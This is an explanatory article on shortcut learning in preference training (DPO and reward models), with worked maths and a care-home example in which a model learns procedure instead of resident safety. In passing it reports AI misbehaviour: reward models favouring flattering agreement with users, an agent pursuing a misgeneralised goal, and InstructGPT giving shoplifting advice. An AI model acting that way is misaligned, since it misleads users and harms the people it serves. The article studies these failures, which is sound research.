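# Shortcut learning in preference optimisation: when a correlated surface cue replaces the intended concept

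## Preference training and what a shortcut is

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a *preference pair*, consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers apply these methods after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Comparisons are popular partly because they are easy to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often judge which of two responses is better more easily than they can write an expert response.

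A preference pair records which of two responses was preferred, but not why. The preferred response may be more honest than the other, but also longer, more formal and closer to what people usually say in such a situation. If these features nearly always occur together, a model can reduce its training error by learning any of them. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when the model learns an accompanying feature instead of the intended one.

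### From comparisons to a training loss

Most preference methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response being preferred depends on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

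The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number, here the difference between the two rewards, into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so the model can learn only from differences between the two responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula to fit a *reward model*, a separate network that gives each response a score. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), the training procedure minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. This is the ordinary loss of a two-way classifier. The language model then practises producing responses that score well, under a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

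$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. The penalty also stops the language model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

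Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. Their derivation begins with a known result: for any given reward, the best policy under the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it disappears from the Bradley-Terry difference. Substituting what remains gives a loss on the language model itself:

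$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the supervised fine-tuned model from which training begins. The ratio $\rho(y)$ therefore measures how much more or less likely training has made a response. Its logarithm, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as an implicit reward.

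The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model constrains the new one. The formula has no explicit penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model still imposes the KL constraint. For the model to imply an 88% preference for the chosen response, the bracketed difference must reach 2. This requires the two log-ratios to differ by 4 when $\beta = 0.5$, and by 20 when $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point before the loss flattens out.

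Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but no term in the expression represents the reason for the label. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly than when it ranks the pair correctly. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair has the same weight.

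RLHF and DPO share this logistic loss, but RLHF uses it to fit a reward model and DPO uses it to fit the language model directly, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other. A reward model only ranks responses, and a flaw in it reaches the language model through a further stage of optimisation. Some experiments instead use *in-context learning*, which leaves the parameters unchanged. They place example choices in the prompt and ask the model to predict the next one.

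### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

The term became established through image and text classification. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues described a range of known failures as shortcut learning and illustrated the idea with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller.

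A shortcut, in their definition, is a decision rule that does well on the training data and on fresh test data from the same source, but fails on data with a different make-up. An overfitted model, by contrast, memorises its training examples and does poorly even on fresh data from the same source. A randomly held-out test set, the usual safeguard in machine learning, therefore detects overfitting but not shortcuts. Shortcuts typically become apparent under a *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in how often features occur or occur together.

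The practical cases in the paper follow the same pattern. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but did surprisingly badly elsewhere, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. The language model BERT beat chance at picking out the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not". Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove these shortcut opportunities, since many of them reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

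Preference learning can fail in the same way. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted reward models to more than 52,000 preference pairs for each of three simulated robot tasks, with labels generated from a known true reward. In a task where a robot feeds a patient, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, yet a robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. The spoon had approached from the front in nearly all the recorded attempts, so the reward model learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore gave an even higher reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The gap was wider in a reaching task, with 96.6% test accuracy and 10% success against 83%. These reward models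 are small networks that take numerical robot states as input, so the results are weak evidence about how often language models fail this way. They do show that a reward model can rank held-out preference pairs accurately and still be badly wrong.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the definition to language. They divide the features a reward model can use in a response into those that carry the desired trait and spurious attributes such as length, tone or agreement with the user. A shortcut exists when the model's accuracy is much lower on pairs where the spurious attributes no longer go with the chosen response. In their example, a reward model is trained on pairs in which the chosen response usually agrees with the user. Given a new pair in which the better response disagrees, the model prefers the flattering one.

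### The terms, and a constructed example

The *target value* is the concept that the training data are meant to teach, such as honesty or avoiding harm. A *surface cue* is a feature, such as length or formal tone, that accompanies the target value in the data but does not itself make a response better. A *convention* is a surface cue that is a social or professional norm, such as following custom, using polite forms, or refusing a request in the standard way. Training data are *confounded* when the target value and a surface cue almost always occur together. In a *conflict pair*, the response with the target value lacks the cue, and the other response has it.

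In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 preference pairs to train an assistant for care-home staff to protect residents from harm. The home's customary procedure after an accident is to call the duty nurse, wait for instructions, and write up the incident. In almost every accident, this is also the safest course. Occasionally it isn't, such as when a resident is bleeding heavily and the nurse doesn't answer the phone.

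| | Follows customary procedure | Departs from customary procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Protects the resident** | "Call the duty nurse and don't move her until the nurse has looked at her." Chosen in 990 pairs. | "Ring for an ambulance now, without waiting for the nurse." Chosen in 10 pairs. |
| **Does not protect the resident** | "Keep trying the duty nurse and wait for instructions," while the bleeding goes on. Rejected in 10 pairs. | "Help her up and don't mention it to anyone." Rejected in 990 pairs. |

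The four kinds of response can form six kinds of pair, but these data contain only two. In 990 pairs, a response that is both protective and customary beats one that is neither, and the other 10 are conflict pairs. A model that always prefers the protective response ranks all 1,000 correctly. A model that always prefers the customary response ranks 990 correctly and would score about 99% on a held-out sample from the same source. On a test containing only conflict pairs, the first model would score 100% and the second would score zero.

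*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to test in-context learning. Its prompts show a user who consistently prefers, for example, formally worded options that avoid harm over informally worded options that serve justice. The test question then swaps the styles, so the model's prediction must follow either the value or the style.

### Wrong labels, wrong goals and ambiguous data

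A model could have learned to put custom before safety in three ways, and the remedy depends on which. One is *mislabelling*. In the care-home data, hurried annotators might have marked "keep trying the duty nurse" as the better response in some of the conflict pairs. Another is a *misspecified goal*. The developer might have told annotators to reward compliance with procedure, in which case they labelled as asked but the instructions were wrong. The third is *ambiguity*, where the labels are correct and the instructions sound, but the pairs fit two concepts almost equally well. More careful annotators would not help, because they would produce the same labels.

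*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how training data can leave it ambiguous what a model will learn. Two settings of a model's parameters can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data, and which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance. The paper reserves the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where the model stays competent while pursuing the wrong aim. In a standard example, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a game-playing agent received reward only for collecting a coin. Throughout training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned the wrong goal of running to the end, even though the reward was correct. The 2025 paper also notes that a misspecified goal and a misgeneralised one can occur together.

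The causes are hard to tell apart in a real system. Shah and colleagues consider InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suspected ambiguity: if training had contained few harmful requests, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But labellers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the model may have correctly learned a questionable specification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed instead that the labels were noisy because labellers had disagreed over such requests. The behaviour alone could not settle the question, which Shah and colleagues left open. The same caution applies to most reports of shortcuts in deployed models.

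Constructed data avoid this difficulty because the experimenter knows the labels are right. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that correct labels can still produce a shortcut in a simplified model.

### Why a convention is harder to call spurious than length

The proof assumes that people's preferences stay the same when a surface cue changes and everything that matters is held fixed. This assumption can also be used to test whether a feature is a surface cue. Length passes easily, at least on reflection, because padding a correct answer with empty sentences does not make it better, even if a tired annotator sometimes prefers the padded version. Custom passes less easily. If the care-home response leaves out the procedure, the next shift may not know what happened, or two people may each assume that the other has called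 for help. A procedure often exists because it protects people in ways that a single exchange doesn't show.

The word "spurious" is part of the trouble because researchers use it in several senses. In statistics it describes a correlation without a causal link, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that only 4% of 287 machine-learning papers relied on that sense. Far more often, researchers objected that a correlation would not generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was one a human would not use (18%). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a judgement about what the developer intended. They also note that a correlation without a causal link can be useful. For example, night-time brightness predicts the tides fairly well because both depend on the moon. Using length as a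 sign of quality clearly fails the relevance standard, whereas using adherence to procedure as a sign of safety meets all four standards as long as accidents are of the usual kind.

Sometimes the conventional answer is the right one. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluates reward models on Moral Stories, a dataset in which one action follows a social norm and the other violates it. The test leaves the norm out of the prompt and treats the norm-following action as better. A reward model with a strong preference for convention would deserve its high score on this test.

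Some people also value convention for its own sake. Ashkinaze and colleagues class formal and informal address as shallow preferences, but their list of deep values, drawn partly from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, includes conformity and tradition. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preference models describe such attitudes badly, because a person may follow a norm by asking what is appropriate to their role, without considering individual benefit. For example, a nurse may follow procedure out of respect for the profession, without mistaking it for something else.

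A convention therefore counts as a surface cue only relative to a stated target value. If the care home wanted an assistant that upholds its procedures, the 990 ordinary pairs would be enough to train it, and the 10 conflict pairs would be mislabelled. But the stated aim is to protect residents, so the labels are correct. The assistant's habit of recommending the duty nurse is a fault only when the nurse does not answer and the assistant still advises waiting.

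## How the training loss gives weight to a correlated cue

In a proof presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Moya and colleagues trace shortcuts learned from correct labels to the training loss. They replace the language model with a much simpler one, whose preferences depend on a small set of weights, and calculate which weights training favours. The result is exact for a simplified version of the loss. For the loss developers use, it holds under some kinds of labelling and fails under others.

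### A language model reduced to weights

The simple model is a *log-linear policy*. It describes each response by a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, and makes the probability of the response proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

Training can change the weights $\theta$ but not the features. Moya and colleagues divide the features into causal ones, $\phi_c$, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, $\phi_s$, which do not. The causal features correspond to the target value and the spurious ones to surface cues. In the care-home example, $\phi_c$ could measure how well the advice protects the resident, and $\phi_s$ whether it follows the customary procedure.

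The reference model belongs to the same family, so training amounts to a change of weights, $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The normalising constants cancel within a pair, and the DPO loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi$$

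This is logistic regression on feature differences. The number $z$ is the pair's *margin*, which is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly.

### The first training step

The gradient of this loss is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(1-\sigma(z))\,\Delta\phi]$. At the start of training the factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is one half for every pair, so the gradient is simply

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$$

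The first step therefore changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses follow custom more often than rejected ones, custom gains weight in this step by the same rule that gives weight to protection.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for recommender systems. It argues that if a feature of the environment is more strongly associated with chosen items than with rejected ones, DPO raises the feature's weight over successive training steps. This must happen if the feature favours the chosen item in every pair. If the data include conflict pairs, the increase is certain only at the first step. Once the model relies on the cue and ranks conflict pairs wrongly, their larger gradients can push the cue's weight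 back down. Whether the cue keeps its weight therefore depends on where training converges.

### Where the simplified loss comes to rest

The exact loss generally has no closed-form solution, so Moya and colleagues approximate it. Near $z = 0$ the curve $1-\sigma(z)$ is almost a straight line, $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{z}{4}$. Putting the line in place of the curve gives a gradient of

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

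and this vanishes where

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average products of the feature differences. Its entry $\Sigma_{sc}$ is positive when the cue and the value tend to favour the same response. The means are not subtracted, because this keeps the formulas simpler. $\Sigma_{sc}$ can therefore be large even if the two features vary independently from pair to pair, as long as both usually favour the chosen response.

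With one value feature and one cue, the solution for the cue's weight is

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the two channels in the paper's main result, Theorem 4.1. *Mean bias*, the term in $\mu_s$, arises when the cue favours the chosen response on average. *Correlation leakage*, the term in $\Sigma_{sc}$, arises when the cue and the value vary together. The theorem requires $\Sigma$ to be positive definite, meaning that no feature difference is a fixed combination of the others across all pairs. Under that condition, if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ is nonzero, the optimum "generically" gives the cue a nonzero weight. The exceptions are distributions where the two terms cancel exactly or the leakage term happens to be zero. These form a set of measure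 zero, so a distribution picked at random would almost never be one of them.

Replacing the curve with a line is equivalent to replacing the loss on each pair with $(z-2)^2/8$ plus a constant. The linearised optimum is therefore a least-squares fit with a target margin of 2 for every pair, which penalises a margin of 3 as much as a margin of 1. The true loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Leakage can put a negative weight on a cue that accompanies the best responses. Suppose the protective response is always chosen. It is better by 1 unit in half the pairs and by 3 units in the other half, and it follows custom only in the second half. Custom then favours the chosen response half the time, so $\mu_s = 0$ and the first step does not change the weight on custom. The linearised optimum nevertheless has a weight of 0.5 on protection and −0.5 on custom, in units of $2/\beta$. Penalising custom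 raises the margin in the first half and lowers it in the second, so both margins equal the target.

### The care-home example in numbers

Suppose again that the protective response wins every comparison, by 1 unit in half the pairs (mild cases) and by 3 units in the other half (serious cases). This time it is also the customary response in a share $p$ of the pairs, equally often in mild and serious cases. The cue difference is $+1$ when the protective response is the customary one and $-1$ when it is not. With $m = 2p - 1$, the averages are

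$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ m \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2m \\ 2m & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and solving the equation gives, in units of $2/\beta$,

$$\text{value weight} = \frac{2(1-m^2)}{5-4m^2}, \qquad \text{convention weight} = \frac{m}{5-4m^2}$$

In a mild conflict pair, the protective response's score is the value weight minus the convention weight. In a serious conflict pair, it is three times the value weight, minus the convention weight. If the score is negative, the model prefers the conventional response.

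| Share $p$ of pairs where custom and protection agree | Value weight | Convention weight | Score in a mild conflict | Score in a serious conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.40 | +1.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 | +0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.51 | −0.30 | +0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.64 |

The linearised optimum starts to follow custom in mild conflicts when $p$ passes about 0.89, and in serious ones when $p$ passes about 0.96. At 0.99, the share in the care-home data, it follows custom in both. The weights change gradually as $p$ rises, but behaviour changes abruptly because the preference in a conflict pair flips as soon as the pair's score crosses zero.

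At $p = 0.95$, the mean-bias term adds 2.56 to the convention weight and the leakage term subtracts 2.05, leaving 0.51. The cue therefore gains weight from its mean bias despite leakage. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance on a cue by the mean square of its contribution to $\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$. In the example, this calculation gives 0.26 for convention and 0.23 for the value at $p = 0.95$. At $p = 0.75$, it gives 0.02 for convention and 0.70 for the value.

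Convention can outweigh the value, even though only the value predicts every label, because the loss favours a margin of 2 for each pair. The value difference is sometimes 1 and sometimes 3, so no single weight on it can bring both kinds of pair to that target. The convention difference is nearly always $+1$, so a single weight on it can bring nearly every pair there. If convention and the value agreed in every pair, the linearised optimum would put all the weight on convention and none on the value.

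### What happens when the mix of cases changes

To find the cost when custom stops being a good guide, Moya and colleagues compare a training distribution $P$ with a distribution $Q$ that the model meets in use. Their yardstick is the expected margin, which separates into a part from the value and a part from the cue:

$$m_D(\theta) = \beta\,\tilde\theta_c^\top \mu_c^{(D)} + \beta\,\tilde\theta_s^\top \mu_s^{(D)}, \qquad D = P \text{ or } Q$$

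Proposition 5.1 states that, when margins are small, moving from $P$ to $Q$ changes the training objective (the negative of the loss) by about half the change in the expected margin. Proposition 5.2 then supposes that the value features have the same averages in both distributions. Only the cue part can change in that case, and the objective changes by about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big)$$

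The loss in performance therefore requires both a model that has put weight on the cue and a setting where the cue predicts the better response less well than it did in training.

The appendix describes several such changes. The cue may stop predicting the better response, or it may start predicting the worse one. Where there are several cues, some may keep their old relation to the better response while others lose it. In one example, the safe responses in training are hedged, but in deployment hedging is equally common in safe and unsafe responses. A model that has learned to reward hedging then underrates safe responses that are direct.

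In the care-home example with $p = 0.95$, the average margin in training is 1.78, of which 0.86 comes from protection and 0.92 from custom. The linearised optimum ranks 97.5% of the pairs correctly, failing only on mild conflicts. If the assistant moves to a home where custom is right only half the time, the average margin falls to 0.86 and accuracy drops to 75%. If custom is right in only 5% of cases, the average margin is about zero and accuracy is 52.5%. The average margin is convenient in proofs, but it can be well above zero even when the model gets a large group of cases wrong.

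Would more data help? Theorem 5.3 addresses this by splitting the model's shortfall on $Q$ into two parts. Let $\theta_Q^\star$ be the best weights for $Q$, $\theta_{\mathrm{train}}$ the weights that unlimited data from $P$ would produce, and $\hat\theta$ the weights learned from $n$ pairs. With $J_Q$ for the objective on $Q$,

$$J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}})}_{\text{shift term}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation term}}$$

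The estimation term comes from random variation in which pairs are sampled. The theorem's bound on it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small bias due to regularisation, so a hundred times as much data cuts the bound about tenfold. The shift term does not depend on $n$. If 5% of pairs are conflicts, a thousand pairs and a million pairs have the same optimum, and the larger set only gives a more precise estimate of it. Changing the proportion of conflicts, or adding pairs in which the two responses are equally good, would move the optimum.

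The theorem gives an upper bound on the shortfall, which cannot show that an error persists. The decomposition shows that it does, but only when $\theta_{\mathrm{train}}$ is not already optimal for $Q$. The bound also requires bounded features, bounded weights, small margins, and a limit on how much more sharply the loss may curve under $Q$ than under $P$. One way to meet the last condition starts by capping how many times more common any type of pair can become under $Q$. If the share of conflict pairs rises from 5% to 95%, they become 19 times as common. A large factor loosens the guarantee on the estimation term but does not change the shift term.

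### How far the result carries over to the exact loss

This analysis assumes that margins are small. According to the paper's appendix, the straight-line approximation is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. In the example at $p = 0.95$, the common pairs, where custom and protection agree, fall outside the accurate range, with margins of about 1.5 in mild cases and 2.3 in serious ones. Changing $\beta$ would not reduce these margins, because $\beta\tilde\theta^\star = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ does not depend on $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the weights but leaves the margins at the optimum unchanged.

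Even within the linearised theory, the convention weight is zero in one exceptional case, when the protective response is better by the same amount in every pair. A suitable weight on protection alone then brings all the margins to exactly 2, leaving no error for a cue to correct. Mean bias and leakage cancel, however often custom and protection coincide. This is one of the measure-zero cases that the theorem sets aside, but any dataset whose value feature simply records "safe" or "unsafe", with one of each in every pair, has this form. A companion post by the researchers, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, claims that spurious features get a high weight whenever their correlation with true value is strong, but the weight also depends on how much the value difference varies from pair to pair.

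With correct labels, the exact loss favours the value over convention more generally. Each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the sum of that feature's differences over all pairs, with each pair's difference multiplied by the positive factor $1-\sigma(z)$. In the example, the value difference is always at least 1 and the convention difference is never more than 1, so each pair raises the value weight by at least as much as the convention weight. Plain gradient descent from the reference model therefore keeps the value weight ahead of the convention weight at every $p$, and the model never favours convention when the two conflict.

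If such training goes on indefinitely, the value weight grows without limit, because the loss on a correctly ranked pair can always fall further. The convention weight levels off. At $p = 0.95$ it settles where $\beta\tilde\theta_s$ is about 1.47, which is half the logarithm of the 19 to 1 odds that convention is right. The cue therefore keeps a nonzero weight here, even with perfect labels and unlimited data, but its share of the total weight approaches zero. The linearised loss gives a different result because it penalises margins above 2. That penalty limits the value weight in the serious cases, which leaves the margin too small in the mild cases, and the convention weight increases it there.

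This outcome depends on the scale of the features. If the model's internal features represented custom twice as strongly, with differences of $\pm 2$ instead of $\pm 1$, the first step would change the weights on protection and custom in the ratio 2 to 1.8. In a mild conflict, custom would then outscore protection by 3.6 to 2. Longer training would reverse this, but fine-tuning often stops after one pass through the data. The linearised optimum does not show this effect, because it ranks the pairs identically on either scale.

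Real labels are seldom perfect, and the type of error matters a lot. Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and respond only to protection, so that they choose the protective response in 73% of mild cases and 95% of serious ones. With unlimited data, the exact loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the annotators' probabilities. Weights of 1 on protection and 0 on custom (after multiplying by $\beta$) match them exactly, and this minimum is unique because the loss is strictly convex. Custom therefore gets no weight, even if it agrees with protection in 95% of pairs. The linearised formula gives weights of 0.55 and 0.25 for the same data, so the weight on custom comes entirely from the approximation.

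This second exception is a bigger problem for the theorem than the first. Distributions of this kind are also a vanishingly small part of all conceivable ones, but the Bradley-Terry model is the standard assumption from which DPO is derived. Moya and colleagues reply in effect that their theory does not need that model and depends only on the statistics of the feature differences, which is correct for the linearised loss. This also means that "generically" refers to all possible combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, regardless of which ones an annotator would be likely to produce.

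Random labelling errors can increase the weight on custom relative to protection, even when the errors are unrelated to custom. Suppose that annotators reverse 5% of the labels at random, regardless of severity or custom. The exact loss at $p = 0.95$ then has its minimum at a weight of about 1.00 on protection and 1.08 on custom (again multiplied by $\beta$), so custom narrowly outweighs protection in mild conflicts. If they reverse 20%, the weights are about 0.34 and 0.64. Because the error rate is constant, the best prediction is equally confident in mild and serious cases. A weight on protection alone would make the prediction three times as confident in serious cases as in mild ones, and adding weight on custom makes the confidence more even. As the error rate rises towards 50%, margins shrink, the linear approximation becomes accurate, and the ratio of the two weights approaches that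 of the linearised optimum, 0.22 to 0.51.

The linearised result is thus a good guide when something keeps the margins small and prevents the value from fully explaining the labels on its own. Random labelling errors can do this. So can a limit on the size of the weights, such as the one Theorem 5.3 assumes, even with Bradley-Terry labels, because when the value weight cannot reach its ideal size, a cue that usually agrees with the value makes up part of the difference. Stopping training early leaves the cue with whatever weight it gained in the first steps. If custom influences the annotators, the cue gets weight under the exact loss too, though the labels then no longer reflect the target value alone.

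In one of the paper's simulations, Moya and colleagues drew labels from a Bradley-Terry annotator who responded only to the causal features, while the causal and spurious features were correlated. The margins soon left the range where the approximation is accurate. The spurious weights rose above the level the theory predicts and then slowly declined, but they were still above it when training stopped after 15,000 steps. This is what one would expect if the exact optimum has no weight on the cue.

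For larger margins, the paper offers a correction that divides the linearised weights by a measure of how far the loss has flattened out. In a simulation where the annotator responded to both causal and spurious features, the correction recovered the size of the learned spurious weights. But because it scales all the weights by the same factor, it cannot change the balance between value and cue. That balance decides the outcome of a conflict pair, and the linearised optimum gets it wrong in the care-home example.

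The theory applies even less directly to a language model, because training can change the features as well as the weights on them. According to the companion post, fine-tuning may alter a model's beliefs, the way it represents features, or the persona it adopts. In support of the simple picture, the post cites evidence that models often represent features linearly, and suggests that reweighting existing features may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. This is plausible for short fine-tuning runs, but it remains a conjecture. Moya and colleagues report the same qualitative pattern in a small neural network and a language model with one billion parameters, which supports the mechanism but doesn't confirm any of the formulas.

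### From DPO to reward models

The argument also applies to reward models with little change. Moya and colleagues note in an appendix that if a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, its training loss is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and reference weights of zero. The linearised optimum is $\theta^\star = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, with the same two channels and the same exceptions.

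In the simple model, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF neither removes the reward model's reliance on the cue nor adds to it. The best policy under the KL penalty changes the weights by $\theta^\star/\beta$, according to the formula from which DPO is derived. This equals $(2/\beta)\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the same change that DPO makes in one stage. In practice, RLHF and DPO can give different results because the reward model may represent responses differently from the language model, and because reinforcement learning leads the language model to produce responses unlike those in the preference pairs.

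The appendix's test of reward models is weak evidence for Theorem 4.1. In its strict comparisons, the cue differs only when one particular value feature differs, and always by the same amount. The two are therefore completely confounded, and gradient training from zero would split the weight equally between them. The theorem requires $\Sigma$ to be positive definite, which it is not here, and concerns data in which the cue gains weight even though conflict pairs are present.

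The effect of a given weight on behaviour depends on how the system chooses its responses. At $p = 0.95$, the linearised optimum scores the customary response 0.59 higher than the protective one in a mild conflict, which implies a preference for it of only about 64%. A system that always outputs the highest-scoring response, the case Moya and colleagues analyse for reward models, would choose the customary one every time. A policy trained under the KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ divides the score difference by $\beta$ before exponentiating, so it would raise the odds of the customary response over the protective one more than 300-fold relative to the reference model.

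## Which concept is learned when two fit the data equally well

If the care-home data contained no conflict pairs, preferring protection and preferring custom would both rank every pair correctly. Which concept the model learned would then depend on how strongly its features represent each one and on what it favoured before this training.

The log-linear model from the previous section shows both influences. Let the chosen response be better by 1 on protection and by $\lambda$ on custom in every pair, where $\lambda$ reflects how strongly the model represents custom. Each gradient step then changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to $\lambda$. By the end, training has added some positive amount $c$ to the weight on protection and $c\lambda$ to the weight on custom. If the model later has to choose between a protective response $y_P$ and a customary response $y_C$, its log-odds are

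$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_P)}{\pi_\theta(y_C)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_P)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_C)} + c\,(1-\lambda^2)$$

Training pushes the model towards custom if $\lambda = 2$ and towards protection if $\lambda = \tfrac12$. If $\lambda = 1$, the last term is zero, and the model resolves the conflict exactly as it would have before preference training.

### Predictive cues and available cues

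A cue's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input and use it. In the formula above, $\lambda$ is a crude measure of availability. When two cues always occur together, they are equally predictive, so a difference in availability can determine which one the network learns.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained deep neural networks (DNNs) to classify simple drawings. In one training set, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to identify the class. The researchers then tested the networks on drawings that combined these features differently, such as an object with the colour of one class and the shape of another.

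All three types of network relied almost entirely on colour, and this changed little across ten random starting points. Two of the networks ignored the other cues, while the third made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the set of matching cues, size became the dominant cue. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. None of these attributes fully explained the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks had also learned an unlabelled cue.

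Scimeca and colleagues explain the networks' preference for some cues over others by simplicity. They measure a rule's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries it out. No procedure can compute this in general, so they estimated it by the size of the smallest network that could memorise the labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. The networks preferred the cues in the same order.

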